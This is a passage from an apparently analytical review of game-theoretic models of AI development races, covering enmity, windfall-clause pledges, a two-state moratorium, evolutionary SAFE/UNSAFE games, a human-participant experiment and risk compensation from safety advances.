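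The comparison changes with enmity:

| Enmity (e) | Safety level, only the winner matters | Risk | Safety level, every team matters | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 17% | 1 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 29% | 0.93 | 14% |
| 0.8 | 0.625 | 37.5% | 0.75 | 44% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 | 75% |

At e = 1, a team gains nothing from avoiding disaster if it loses, so a second dangerous AI adds danger without making the teams more careful. Below an enmity of about 0.76, teams care enough about what happens if they lose that the second AI makes them much more careful, and the race with two dangerous AIs is safer than the race with one.

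Gan finds a related pattern when he adds laboratories to his model. If each laboratory adds a fixed danger, the laboratories may slow down as their number grows, but total risk still rises in every case he calculates, from one to five laboratories. He describes this as a numerical result that need not hold in general.

Jensen and colleagues solve their model twice, first assuming that only the winner can cause a disaster and then that every developer can. Some of their policy conclusions hold in both cases. A large enough subsidy to a single developer makes disaster as unlikely as one likes, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can be careful without losing the race. The best use of a smaller subsidy can depend on the case. If only the winner can cause a disaster, and two developers disagree strongly enough about how hard safety is, it is better to subsidise the one that thinks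 it is hard. That does not always hold when every developer can cause a disaster, probably because a careless loser remains dangerous. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by computer at selected parameter values and did not prove them.

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study of a race game with many rounds, unsafe choices add to a company's risk throughout the race, but still only the winner or tied winners face a random draw for a setback at the end. Other models drop the single draw at the finish. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), each advance in the technology adds risk, as if disaster lay at an unknown threshold, so risk stops growing when the firms stop.

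### What a disaster leaves behind

The payoff of 0 after a disaster looks like an assumption that everything is lost, but a player's choices depend only on how the three outcomes compare. Suppose a team gets 1 for winning safely, 1 − w if a rival wins safely and v after a disaster. Subtracting v from every payoff and dividing by 1 − v leaves the team's decisions unchanged and restores the 2013 scale, with an enmity of

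e = w/(1 − v).

A milder disaster therefore has the same effect as greater enmity, because teams with less to lose take more risk. If w = 0.5 and disaster leaves nothing, e is 0.5, and two teams with µ = 1 and no information choose total safety. If disaster instead leaves each team with half the value of winning, e is 1 and the risk of disaster is 50 percent.

In a footnote, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* extends its model to disasters of this milder kind, such as an AI that wrecks critical infrastructure at great human cost, after which society recovers. It keeps the payoff of 0 for every firm, which it says might be realistic if governments responded by banning the technology altogether. The equations stay the same, but a reader who applies them to a recoverable disaster should also use a higher value of e.

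### A pledge to give away the winnings

The paper mainly studies the pledge from the previous section, under which the winner gives a share τ of its profits to good causes. If s is the winner's safety level and e_wc again measures how much firms dislike the donations, the winner's payoff becomes (1 − τe_wc)s, and a loser's becomes ((1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − e_wc))s.

If firms pledge everything, so that τ = 1, winner and loser both get (1 − e_wc)s. Nobody gains by winning, so every firm chooses total safety. Firms that don't yet know their capabilities will sign if 1 − e_wc is more than they expect to get from an ordinary race. The paper's main example has two firms, e = 0.5, µ = 2 and capabilities that become public once the race starts. An ordinary race is then worth about 0.58 to each firm, so they accept a total pledge if e_wc is below about 0.42.

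More competitors, greater enmity or a lower µ makes the ordinary race worth less to firms, so they become willing to sign a less attractive clause. Bova, Müller and Harack conclude that the case for joining is strongest when the race is most dangerous.

The finding that a total pledge brings total safety doesn't depend on the 2013 disaster rule. Once winning has no value, cutting precautions only adds danger, whichever increasing function f links precautions to success, and whether or not losers can cause a disaster. The firms' willingness to sign does depend on f. For two teams with e = 1, µ = 1 and no information during the race, the highest acceptable e_wc is 0.75 if f(s) = s, 0.69 if f(s) = 1 − (1 − s)² and 0.5 if f(s) = s². In the last case the race is already safe, and firms sign only to insure against losing.

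The paper also considers firms that negotiate after learning each other's capabilities. Suppose the leader would choose a safety level of 0.5 without a clause and e_wc is 0.4. A pledge of 62.5 percent is just enough for total safety, and it raises the leader's payoff from 0.5 to 0.75. Whenever such a clause can benefit everyone, the leader prefers the smallest pledge that secures total safety.

This result depends on the 2013 rule. If precautions instead have diminishing returns, so that the chance of success is, for example, 1 − (1 − s)², the last bit of safety adds almost nothing to that chance, but the last bit of the pledge still costs the leader money. So the leader would prefer a slightly weaker clause and slightly less than total safety.

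Bova, Müller and Harack also argue that early pledges are credible, because firms that later learn their capabilities would rather keep the clause than have none. Their condition for this is that τ is no more than (1 − s)/e_wc, where s is the safety level the leader would choose without a clause. In the main example, with everything pledged and e_wc at 0.4, the leader meets the condition in only about 28 percent of races. In 56 percent of races, the leader is so far ahead that it would be totally safe without a clause, so it can only lose by giving its profits away. The eventual leader would therefore usually want to escape the early clause that guarantees total safety.

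### A moratorium between two states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint from May 2026, examines whether each of two rival states could find it in its own interest to stop racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly all economically relevant work. Each state either pauses, with safety s = 1, or races, with s = 0.85. As in the 2013 model, the winner avoids catastrophe with probability s, so a winner that races has a 15 percent chance of causing one.

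Chance also affects who wins. If both states make the same choice, the more capable one wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead and σ is technological uncertainty. A state that races against a pausing rival multiplies its odds of winning by e^((1 − s)/σ). With σ = 0.1, the factor is about 4.5, which raises the chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent if the states are equally capable.

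A state gets 1 for a safe win, 1 − W for a safe loss and −C after a catastrophe. Here W is the winner's advantage and C is the cost of losing control. The preprint derives the value of C at which each state would switch from racing to pausing, first if its rival pauses and then if its rival races. For equally capable states, its formulas give these ranges:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Both race | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
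|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |

The preprint calls these three situations Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. In the Trust range, each state will pause if it expects the other to. A fourth situation, Subversion, can arise only when one state is more capable than the other. With W = 1, σ = 0.1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader pauses whatever its rival does once C exceeds about 1.4, but the weaker state keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the weaker state takes advantage by racing.

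The restriction to two choices produces the preprint's new situations, Trust and Subversion. The preprint attributes them partly to the possibility that C is greater than 1, which it presents as a departure from Armstrong and colleagues. But the rescaling above turns its payoffs into the 2013 payoffs with e = W/(1 + C), and its thresholds depend on W and C only through that ratio. With W = 1, for example, a catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good (C = 9) is equivalent to an enmity of 0.1.

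The 15 percent comes from surveys of AI researchers. In one, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Median forecasts of extinction are often around 5 percent, and the preprint uses 15 percent to cover other catastrophes as well, such as a permanent loss of control. But the surveys didn't ask how much risk a racing state creates. As Gan notes of similar estimates, a forecast that allows for every way AI might develop should be lower than one that assumes development at full speed.

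In this model, 1 − s sets both the probability of catastrophe and the racing state's extra speed, so raising one raises the other. Suppose racing carried Gan's baseline risk of 75 percent, so that s = 0.25. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, two equally capable states could then remain stuck in a mutual race until C reached about 300, since each would fear a much faster rival. If the risk were 75 percent but the speed advantage stayed at 15 percent, a state would do better to pause at any positive C, even against a racing rival. A greater danger therefore makes mutual racing far harder to escape if more dangerous development is also faster, and impossible to sustain if it isn't.

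The Trust range depends heavily on winner-only risk. If a state's rival is racing, pausing lowers the total risk only from 15 to about 12 percent, because the rival will probably win anyway, so the state races too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a stronger conclusion. In its model, the winner and the loser suffer the same catastrophe, so the harm cancels out of the equilibrium conditions and the players race however large it is.

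If both states' systems can cause the catastrophe independently, joining the race raises the total risk from 15 to about 28 percent. Under that assumption, the Trust range in the top row of the table shrinks from 1.6–8.9 to 1.3–1.6, and above 1.6 each state pauses whatever the other does. The preprint lists as a limitation that a state that loses the race might still build its own superintelligence. Accounting for this would strengthen the preprint's case for a moratorium, at least between equally capable states.

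Its "pause" is also an unusual moratorium, because two pausing states still compete and one of them wins the full benefit of a superintelligence that is certain to be safe. The payoffs include no loss from waiting and no chance that the problem proves unsolvable. Under a real moratorium, both states might go without that benefit for decades.

The preprint argues that a moratorium is becoming more likely, citing signs that people see a loss of control as increasingly costly. More than 30,000 people signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause, and 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks later that year. Both show concern, but the thresholds depend on the cost of catastrophe relative to the advantage of winning. Governments may have come to value that advantage more over the same years, and the preprint doesn't measure how much they value it.

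Limiting the states to two choices, pausing or racing, also lowers the value of C needed for mutual pausing. If equally capable states could pick any safety level from 0 to 1, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the only symmetric equilibrium would be s = 0.2(1 + C), or total safety once C reaches 4. Mutual pausing would then require C to be at least 4 instead of 1.6, because a state could cut its precautions slightly instead of abandoning the pause. The preprint's guess is that a third option between pausing and racing would be rational only in very specific circumstances. On these numbers, the states would choose a level between 0.85 and 1 only if C lay between 3.25 and 4. At lower values of C they would be less careful than the preprint's racing states, with a safety level of 0.4 at C = 1.

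## Races over many rounds, where safety means slower progress

In the 2013 model, each team picks its safety level once, so the model cannot represent a developer that skips its precautions for a month and then resumes them. *To regulate or not*, by The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts, models two developers competing over many rounds. In each round, each developer either takes its precautions (SAFE) or skips them (UNSAFE). The prize at the end is supremacy in some field of AI, which need not be AGI.

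### The rules of the race

A SAFE round costs the developer k and moves it forward one step, while an UNSAFE round costs nothing and moves it forward v steps, where v is greater than 1. A developer that always plays SAFE therefore finishes a race of T steps in T rounds, and one that always plays UNSAFE finishes in T/v. The first to finish wins the prize, B, and developers that finish together share it.

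The market also pays a benefit, b, in each round, which the developers divide in proportion to their speeds. If outsiders discover that a developer is skipping precautions, which happens with probability d in each UNSAFE round, it earns nothing from the market in that round. Its payoff for one round, before any prize, is then:

| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Developer plays SAFE | b/2 − k | (1 − d)b/(v + 1) + db − k |
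| Developer plays UNSAFE | (1 − d)vb/(v + 1) | (1 − d²)b/2 |

Skipping precautions can also cause a setback, in which the developer loses everything it has earned in the race, including the prize. A developer that skips them in every round suffers a setback with probability r, and one that skips them in half the rounds does so with probability r/2.

Han and colleagues allow three strategies. A developer can always play SAFE, always play UNSAFE, or start with SAFE and then copy what its rival did in the previous round.

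### How a strategy spreads

The teams in the 2013 model calculate their best choice. Han and colleagues instead use evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whoever is doing well. They simulate a population of 100 developers who race against each other in pairs. From time to time one developer compares its average payoff with another's and adopts the other's strategy with probability

1/(1 + exp(−β(other's payoff − own payoff))),

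where β measures how strongly success attracts imitators. If β is 0.1 and the other strategy earns 10 more, the developer copies it 73 percent of the time. Occasionally a developer tries a strategy at random. The method gives the share of time that the population spends on each strategy in the long run.

When two strategies compete, the population tends towards the risk-dominant one, meaning the one that earns more on average against an opponent equally likely to use either. Risk dominance gives a single answer even when "everyone careful" and "everyone careless" are both Nash equilibria.

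In a short race, the prize per round, B/T, is far larger than the market benefit, so only the prize matters. Measured in units of B/T, two careful developers earn 1/2 each per round. Two careless developers earn (1 − r)v/2 each, because they finish sooner but may lose everything. A careless developer facing a careful one earns (1 − r)v, and the careful one earns nothing. Two careful developers do better than two careless ones if 1/2 > (1 − r)v/2, which means

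r > 1 − 1/v.

Careful play is risk-dominant if 1/2 + 0 > (1 − r)(v + v/2), which means

r > 1 − 1/(3v).

If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. When the risk is below 0.33, careless play spreads and the developers earn more than they would from careful play, so Han and colleagues call this the innovation zone. Between 0.33 and 0.78, careless play still spreads but the developers earn less than they would from careful play, and they call this the dilemma zone. Above 0.78, careful play spreads and also earns the developers more.

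### A race of one hundred steps

One of the paper's own cases has T = 100, B = 10,000, b = 4, k = 1, v = 1.5 and d = 0.5. Two careful developers each get 50 per round from the prize and 1 from the market. If r = 0.6, a careless developer facing a careful one gets 0.4 × (150 + 1.2), or about 60. The table gives average payoffs per round at four levels of risk:

| Risk (r) | Both careful | Careless against careful | Careful against careless | Both careless | What spreads |
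|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 51 | 121 | 1.8 | 61 | careless play |
| 0.6 | 51 | 60 | 1.8 | 31 | careless play |
| 0.7 | 51 | 45 | 1.8 | 23 | careless play |
| 0.9 | 51 | 15 | 1.8 | 8 | careful play |

At a disaster risk of 0.6, each developer does better by being careless whatever its rival does, so both end up with a payoff of 31 instead of the 51 they would get if both were careful. At 0.7, a developer would be careful if it were sure its rival would be too. Careless play still spreads, because a careful developer gets almost nothing against a careless one.

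Detection hardly matters in this race, because a careless developer that is caught loses only that round's sales and still collects the prize. Outsiders catch it in half its rounds. Even if they caught it in every round, at r = 0.6 it would earn more than by being careful, with 60 instead of 51 against a careful rival and 30 instead of 3 against a careless one. Han and colleagues tried penalties that last for many rounds, and the thresholds for short races stayed the same.

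Adding competitors widens the dilemma zone. With five teams and the same speeds, its lower limit stays at 0.33 but its upper limit rises from 0.78 to 0.94, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one careless team, which then wins.

### When is careless play harmless?

The innovation zone depends on measuring payoffs per round. At a risk of 0.2, two careless developers expect 4,080 each from the whole race, and two careful ones expect 5,100 each. The careless pair expects more per round only because it finishes in 67 rounds instead of 100. Measuring per round is reasonable if a developer can move on to another race as soon as one ends. If the race happens only once and finishing earlier has no value, any risk above zero makes the careless pair worse off, and the innovation zone disappears.

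The paper also defines "social welfare" as the developers' average payoff, which leaves out the public. At a risk of 0.2, the careless pair's combined advantage over the race is 1,360, and they can expect 0.4 setbacks between them. If each setback harmed outsiders by more than 3,400, about a third of the value of the prize, the harm would outweigh the gain. The developers would still behave the same way, since none of that harm falls on them.

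### A loss that only the careless developer bears

In the 2013 model and in Fudenberg and Koh's game, a disaster harms every developer, but in *To regulate or not*, a careful developer keeps its earnings when its rival has a setback. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, supports the second approach by contrasting AI with climate change. The risks of climate change fall on everyone, while AI developers compete for a prize that goes mostly to the winner and face "more individualised risk profiles". This describes a failed product or a lawsuit well, but not an AI system that escapes human control.

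Han and colleagues test the assumption by letting a setback also destroy some or all of the careful rival's payoff. In short races their thresholds don't change, because a careful developer facing a careless one has already lost the prize and has almost nothing left to lose. In the example with r = 0.6, sharing the loss completely lowers the careful developer's payoff from 1.8 to 0.7. This resembles an enmity of 1 in the 2013 model, where a losing team gains nothing from avoiding disaster.

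The conclusion changes if a disaster also destroys something the developers own outside the race. As an illustration that goes beyond the paper, suppose that each careless developer can separately cause a disaster, and that each developer takes a single extra loss, L, if one or both do. At a risk of 0.6, careful play becomes risk-dominant once L exceeds about 3,000, less than a third of the prize. At a risk of 0.2, an L of 1,900 is enough to make two careless developers worse off than two careful ones, but careless play keeps spreading until L reaches about 24,000. A shared loss therefore makes developers more careful and turns much of the innovation zone into a dilemma.

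### Races with no end in sight

If a race takes a million rounds, the prize per round is negligible and developers earn almost everything from the market. With b = 4, k = 1 and no detection, two careful developers earn 1 each per round and two careless ones earn 2(1 − r), so careful play is better for them only if r is above 0.5. But the strategy of copying the rival becomes risk-dominant against careless play once r exceeds 0.25. When r is between 0.25 and 0.5, developers may therefore play carefully even though they would earn more if both were careless. Han and colleagues conclude that in long races it may be necessary to encourage risk-taking.

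This result occurs because the payoff formula gives no chance of a setback to a developer that copies a careless rival, even though that developer skips its precautions in every round except the first. If it faced the same risk as its rival, both thresholds would be 0.5 and the excess caution would disappear. The same happens in the paper's version with a fully shared loss, where the risk does reduce the copying developer's payoff.

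The formula would be justified if only the winner faced the risk, since a developer that copies stays slightly behind and never wins. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, which reuses the model, ties the risk to precautions that the winning team has skipped, but *To regulate or not* describes it as a risk to any developer that plays UNSAFE. Detection can also produce excess caution in long races, because a careful developer takes the whole market whenever outsiders catch its rival playing UNSAFE.

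### Safety as a yes-or-no choice

In the 2013 model, a team can cut its safety level by a tiny amount, and teams differ in capability. Here all developers are equally capable, and a developer can go faster only by skipping its precautions entirely for a round. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* notes that real behaviour lies between full precautions and none, but allows only those two options to keep the problem manageable. It predicts that mixed or conditional strategies would make little difference in short races.

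*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) casts doubt on that expectation. It studies a similar game with a fourth strategy, which starts with UNSAFE and then copies the rival. Against a developer that is always careful, this strategy skips precautions once, stays half a step ahead for the rest of the race and wins with almost no risk. When it is available, always playing SAFE is not a Nash equilibrium at any of the risk levels studied, even 90 percent. In the hundred-step race with r = 0.9, a single UNSAFE round would carry a risk of 0.9 percent, and if half a step were enough to finish first, the developer taking that risk would win the whole prize instead of half. The range in which high risk makes everyone careful therefore depends partly on how few strategies the model includes.

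The original model also assumes that every developer is equally likely to meet every other. The heterogeneous-settings paper places developers on networks instead. When a few developers have far more connections than the rest, careless play spreads less in short races, and the dilemma zone shrinks but does not disappear. On evenly connected networks, almost nothing changes. The improvement largely vanishes when the simulation divides each developer's earnings by its number of connections. It therefore seems to come from well-connected developers profiting from many races at once, which they could not do in a single race to AGI.

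Han and colleagues name other gaps in their model. Repeated unsafe work might slow the whole field, for instance by damaging trust in AI, but the model keeps T fixed. AGI would probably require solving several problems, each with its own race. They used theory because there was little data on the race, and they did not estimate v or r for AI.

### People playing the race

Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and 340 completed the experiment. Each participant played a company competing with another participant's company, and in each round both chose SAFE or UNSAFE.

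A SAFE choice moved the company forward one step and an UNSAFE choice 1.5 steps. In each round, two SAFE players earned 1 unit each, and two UNSAFE players earned 2 each. If the choices differed, the UNSAFE player earned 2.4 and the SAFE player 0.6. These are the payoffs of the 2019 model with b = 4, k = 1 and no detection. After five rounds, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. When it ended, the player with more steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

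A player that won or tied could still suffer a setback and lose all its earnings from the race, while the loser faced no such risk. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had played UNSAFE, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

| Maximum risk | Expected payoff if both always play SAFE | Expected payoff if both always play UNSAFE | Participants analysed | UNSAFE choices from round 2 |
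|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 136 | 56% |

The researchers preregistered the hypothesis that people would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, but they found no difference. Participants' willingness to take risks, measured with a choice between gambles, also did not predict how often they played UNSAFE.

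The researchers added the 10 percent group later, after seeing that people weren't behaving as their original model predicted. That group played UNSAFE somewhat more often than the other two. However, 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group, and the difference in play is not statistically significant in regressions that control for nationality and other characteristics.

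People responded to risk much less than the theory predicts. If players reliably copy successful strategies, the evolutionary model predicts almost constant UNSAFE play when the risk is 10 percent and almost none when it is 90 percent. To match the data, the researchers made random changes of strategy more common and set β, which controls how strongly payoffs influence copying, to 0.01. With β that low, a player copies a strategy that earns 30 units more only 57 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. The fitted model reproduces the small differences between the groups largely because payoffs have so little influence in it.

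### Does falling behind make people careless?

After the registered hypotheses failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to follow their rivals. In a regression on 2,888 decisions, the odds that a player chose UNSAFE were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had done so in the previous round. This estimate is uncertain because some pairs may have been more reckless than others from the start. In the registered type of regression, which gives each pair its own baseline, the coefficient is less than half as large as in the comparable main regression and narrowly misses statistical significance.

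The paper's title refers to its finding that players who fell behind became more likely to choose UNSAFE. After a round in which both players had chosen SAFE, the odds of choosing UNSAFE were about a third higher for each step by which a player trailed. This estimate is barely significant (p = 0.048) in the regression that controls for the player's first move, and not significant without that control (p = 0.11). Among players who had just chosen UNSAFE, the estimates suggest that leaders were slightly more likely to choose it again. The word "drives" in the title is therefore too strong for this evidence, and the researchers caution against interpreting these associations as causal.

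The effect of trailing is hard to estimate, partly because a player's position in this race depends on its past choices. Both players complete the same number of rounds, so a player is behind only if it has played UNSAFE less often than its rival. People who prefer to be careful will therefore tend to trail, and the regression has to separate that preference from the effect of trailing.

The rules also give a trailing player a reason other than fear to be careless. UNSAFE earns 1.4 units more than SAFE in every round, whatever the rival does, and only a winner or tied player can suffer a setback. A player with no hope of catching up should therefore always play UNSAFE. For a leader in the 90 percent group, one more UNSAFE round out of nine adds 10 percentage points to the chance of losing more than 100 units. Trailing players also cut corners in some models of races between states, but in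 this experiment their carelessness could not cause a disaster unless they caught up.

The same rule makes losing attractive when the risk is high. In a nine-round race with a 90 percent risk of disaster, a player who starts with SAFE and then copies an always-UNSAFE rival loses but keeps 16.6 units, while the rival wins but can expect only 11.8. Few AI companies would find coming second attractive.

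### What laboratory play can and cannot show

An experiment like this can test whether people facing these exact payoffs reach the equilibrium. The volunteers mostly didn't, even with the payoffs on their screens, so the theory needs some other support before anyone applies it to companies. The results also give some reason to study how developers react to each other's latest moves.

The researchers chose the speed advantage of unsafe AI work and the probability of a disaster, so the experiment is not evidence about the real value of either. It also can't show that competition made people careless, because nobody played alone for comparison. Fernández Domingos and Han list further limits: the races were short, the risk was private, and real developers face regulators and care about their reputations.

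Participants could also see their rival's last choice and accumulated risk after every round. AI companies know much less about each other's precautions, and if developers mainly respond to what rivals do, their choices depend heavily on what they can observe. In the journal version of *To regulate or not*, Han and colleagues note that believing there is a race can be enough to start one.

The players were individuals with an average age of 28 competing for a few pounds, not organisations with boards, investors and safety staff. Results may depend heavily on who is playing. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, language models played the same race with the same payoffs and followed more extreme policies than people did.

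## The tradeoff between safety and performance, and why safer technology can invite more risk

In both the 2013 model and Han and colleagues' race of many rounds, precautions hold a developer back at a rate that stays fixed throughout the race. But much AI safety research aims to lower that rate by finding ways to make systems safer without making them much less capable. From 2021, Robert Trager, Allan Dafoe, Eoghan Stafford, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Paolo Bova used models to ask whether success in such research would make the race less dangerous.

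### A curve that research can move

Their work starts from a curve that gives the highest performance a developer can reach at each level of safety. Modeling Cooperation, which built a web app for exploring the model, compares this curve to the tradeoff between risk and return on the stock market. A developer that accepts more risk can expect a more capable system, and so a larger benefit, as long as it avoids a disaster. In the 2013 model, by contrast, a safe win is worth 1 however capable the winning system is.

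The 2013 formula p = c − s is a special case in which the curve is a straight line and a team's capability sets its height. In the newer model, the curve can bend, and research can lift it. After an advance, a developer can build a system that is safer but no less capable, more capable but no less safe, or something in between. Jensen and colleagues also model how cheaper computing power widens a developer's options.

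*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, a page from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), introduces the model with a puzzle. Researchers find a way to align many AI systems (make them act according to people's values) with a small loss in performance, and they tell all the relevant companies and governments. Several years later, the systems that companies deploy are just as risky as before. Trager and his co-authors explain this by risk compensation, the taking of more risk because an activity has become safer.

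### How rivals use up a safety advance

A small change to the 2013 model produces this effect. The numbers here are illustrative and do not come from Trager and his co-authors. Suppose there are two teams, neither knows its own capability or the other's, and e = 1 and µ = 1. Let s be the performance a team gives up for safety, and f(s) the chance that its AI avoids disaster if it wins. As derived earlier, the teams are in equilibrium when f(s)/f′(s) = µ/(en) = 1/2. Without any advance in safety technology, f(s) = s, so each team gives up 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50 percent.

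Now suppose researchers publish a technique that adds 0.2 to every system's chance of avoiding disaster, so that f(s) = s + 0.2. If the teams changed nothing in response, the winner's AI would work safely with probability 0.7 and the risk of disaster would fall to 30 percent.

But the advance also makes winning more valuable, because the winner is now more likely to avoid disaster and enjoy the prize. A team that gives up slightly less performance, by an amount ε, gains 0.7ε from its better chance of winning and loses 0.5ε from the greater danger when it wins, so both teams shift towards performance. They stop when the gain no longer exceeds the loss, which happens when the winner's chance of avoiding disaster is back at 0.5. Each team then gives up 0.3 of performance instead of 0.5, so both have more powerful systems, and each still wins half the time.

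Other kinds of advance have different effects in the same race:

| Advance | Chance of success, f(s) | Risk if teams did not react | Performance given up in equilibrium | Risk in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | s | 50% | 0.5 | 50% |
| Adds 0.2 for every system | s + 0.2 | 30% | 0.3 | 50% |
| Multiplies every system's chance by 1.5 | 1.5s | 25% | 0.5 | 25% |
| Helps the most powerful systems most | 0.3 + 0.5s, or s if higher | 45% | 0 | 70% |

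A safety advance that adds the same amount to every system's chance of success is completely offset by the extra risk teams take. An advance that multiplies the chance of success keeps its full benefit, because it helps careful systems more than reckless ones and so leaves each team as willing to give up performance as before. In the last row, the technique makes many systems safer and none more dangerous, yet the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 70 percent. This happens because a team that takes no precautions now has a 30 percent chance of success instead of facing certain disaster, so careful work adds less than it did.

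Whether extra risk-taking cancels part, all or more than all of a safety advance's benefit depends on which systems the advance helps. Modeling Cooperation also finds cases where an advance raises total risk, but considers them highly unlikely in practice. In its model, they arise only if the advance works at all levels of performance and one particular rule decides who wins. The 70 percent above comes from assuming instead that an advance mostly helps the least careful teams, which seems more plausible.

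Evidence from outside AI that safer technology invites more risk is mixed. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously, but many later studies found little compensation or none. Economists have found some of the clearest evidence of compensation in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, where drivers gain places by going faster. Ordinary drivers gain little from speed, so if AI developers are more like racing drivers, studies of seat belts will underestimate how strongly they react to safer technology.

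### Developers at the limit of performance

Suppose the technique adds 0.7 to every system's chance of success instead of 0.2. The teams again want to trade safety for performance, but they can't go further once they are giving up no performance for safety. At that point the chance of success is 0.7, so the risk is 30 percent. Trager and his co-authors call this limit the performance boundary, the point beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive.

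In this race, an advance that adds 0.5 or less has no effect on the risk, and only the part beyond 0.5 reduces it. Modeling Cooperation describes the same pattern in the web app, where total safety begins to rise only once alignment is easy enough for companies to reach the boundary. Safety research is therefore most certain to help when developers care little about safety, since they are already at the boundary and can't respond by building anything more powerful. If they are fairly careful, small advances may only lead them to take more risk.

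The boundary itself may move, because a technique that makes systems safer may also help researchers build better ones. Even developers at the boundary would then offset part of the safety gain. Modeling Cooperation leaves this out of the model but expects these developers to offset less of the gain than those far from the boundary.

### Are developers holding back?

Risk compensation therefore occurs only if developers are holding back for the sake of safety. Some people who work on AI risk doubt that they are. They think developers may already be going about as fast as they can, and may continue until they either succeed or cause a catastrophe. If so, safety research would not lead developers to take more risks, and safer technology would lower the chance of disaster.

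Developers may hold back more as AI becomes more powerful. When AI systems can do little harm, fear of disaster hardly affects what companies build. If a future system offered enormous benefits but carried a serious chance of catastrophe, its developer might hold back a great deal, and might then go ahead if a new technique halved the danger.

Even a developer with no rivals faces a tradeoff between safety and performance. Let C be the power of the system it deploys, measured by the benefit it brings, and let S be the state of safety knowledge. The chance of avoiding disaster is 1 − C/S. The developer values life without the system at 1 and a disaster at 0, so its expected payoff is (1 − C/S)(C + 1). This is highest at C = (S − 1)/2, but the technology limits C to 2.

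| Safety knowledge (S) | Power chosen (C) | Risk of disaster | Developer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 25% | 1.13 |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 1.33 |
| 5 | 2 | 40% | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2 | 20% | 2.4 |
| 20 | 2 | 10% | 2.7 |

At first, better safety knowledge makes disaster more likely, because it turns a system that was too dangerous to use into one worth the risk. After S = 5, the developer has reached the limit, and each further advance in safety knowledge reduces the risk. Aviation may have followed a similar path. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the first prototypes did, hardly anyone would fly and crashes would kill very few people.

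The developer's payoff rises in every row, so its reaction isn't a mistake. But people who share the danger and not the benefits have reason to see it differently. Modeling Cooperation notes that worrying risk compensation can occur without competition, and is more likely where a technology harms outsiders and no regulator intervenes.

The size of the effect also depends on what developers believe. If they overestimate how well a technique works, they will take on too much extra risk. Some safety work, such as testing for dangerous capabilities, makes developers more cautious by showing them how dangerous their systems are, without making the systems safer. This work may be especially useful when developers disagree, since the one that most underestimates the danger is most likely to press ahead. Developers may also take a long time to respond to an advance, and the risk is lower until they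 do.

### Who adopts the safer methods?

Although every developer uses the breakthrough in the puzzle about the wasted breakthrough, a 2026 argument for stronger regulation is based on the case where only some adopt new safeguards. If researchers show that laboratories need more safeguards but nobody forces laboratories to adopt them, cautious laboratories will do so and slow down while reckless ones carry on. The reckless ones then build more capable systems, which attract more investment and help with further research, so their lead grows. On this view, when regulation is weak, more safety research could put a more reckless laboratory in the lead.

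The argument has force if the research shows that safety needs more testing or time, because only laboratories that care about safety will do the extra work. If the research instead lets laboratories be safe while giving up less performance, the cautious laboratory gains most. In the earlier race, a laboratory that insisted on a 90 percent chance of success had to give up 0.9 units of performance. With a technique that adds 0.2 to safety, it has to give up only 0.7. A reckless rival that used to give up 0.1 can save at most that 0.1, so the cautious laboratory catches up by at least 0.1. The argument also assumes that caution slows a laboratory enough to matter, which its supporters acknowledge is one of its weaker points.

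*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a game between a regulator, a company that creates a general-purpose AI, and specialists who adapt it for particular uses. It treats safety and performance as separate attributes of the technology. A weak minimum safety standard that applies only to the specialists can lower safety in a wide range of settings. Suitable standards for both the company and the specialists can raise safety and performance together, because each can then rely on the other to do its part.

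### Waiting to learn

Governments also decide whether to delay a risky technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that during the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller feared a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and urged the US government to wait while scientists did more calculations. The scientists found that ignition was very unlikely, though some worried until after the first test in 1945. Uncertainty about Germany's progress only partly explains why the US pressed on, because the project kept taking risks after it was clear that Germany would lose.

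*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models two states in a race for a technology that endangers both. Each state can deploy the technology now or wait until it has learned how to reduce the danger. A state that deploys early can also choose between a powerful version and a tamer one.

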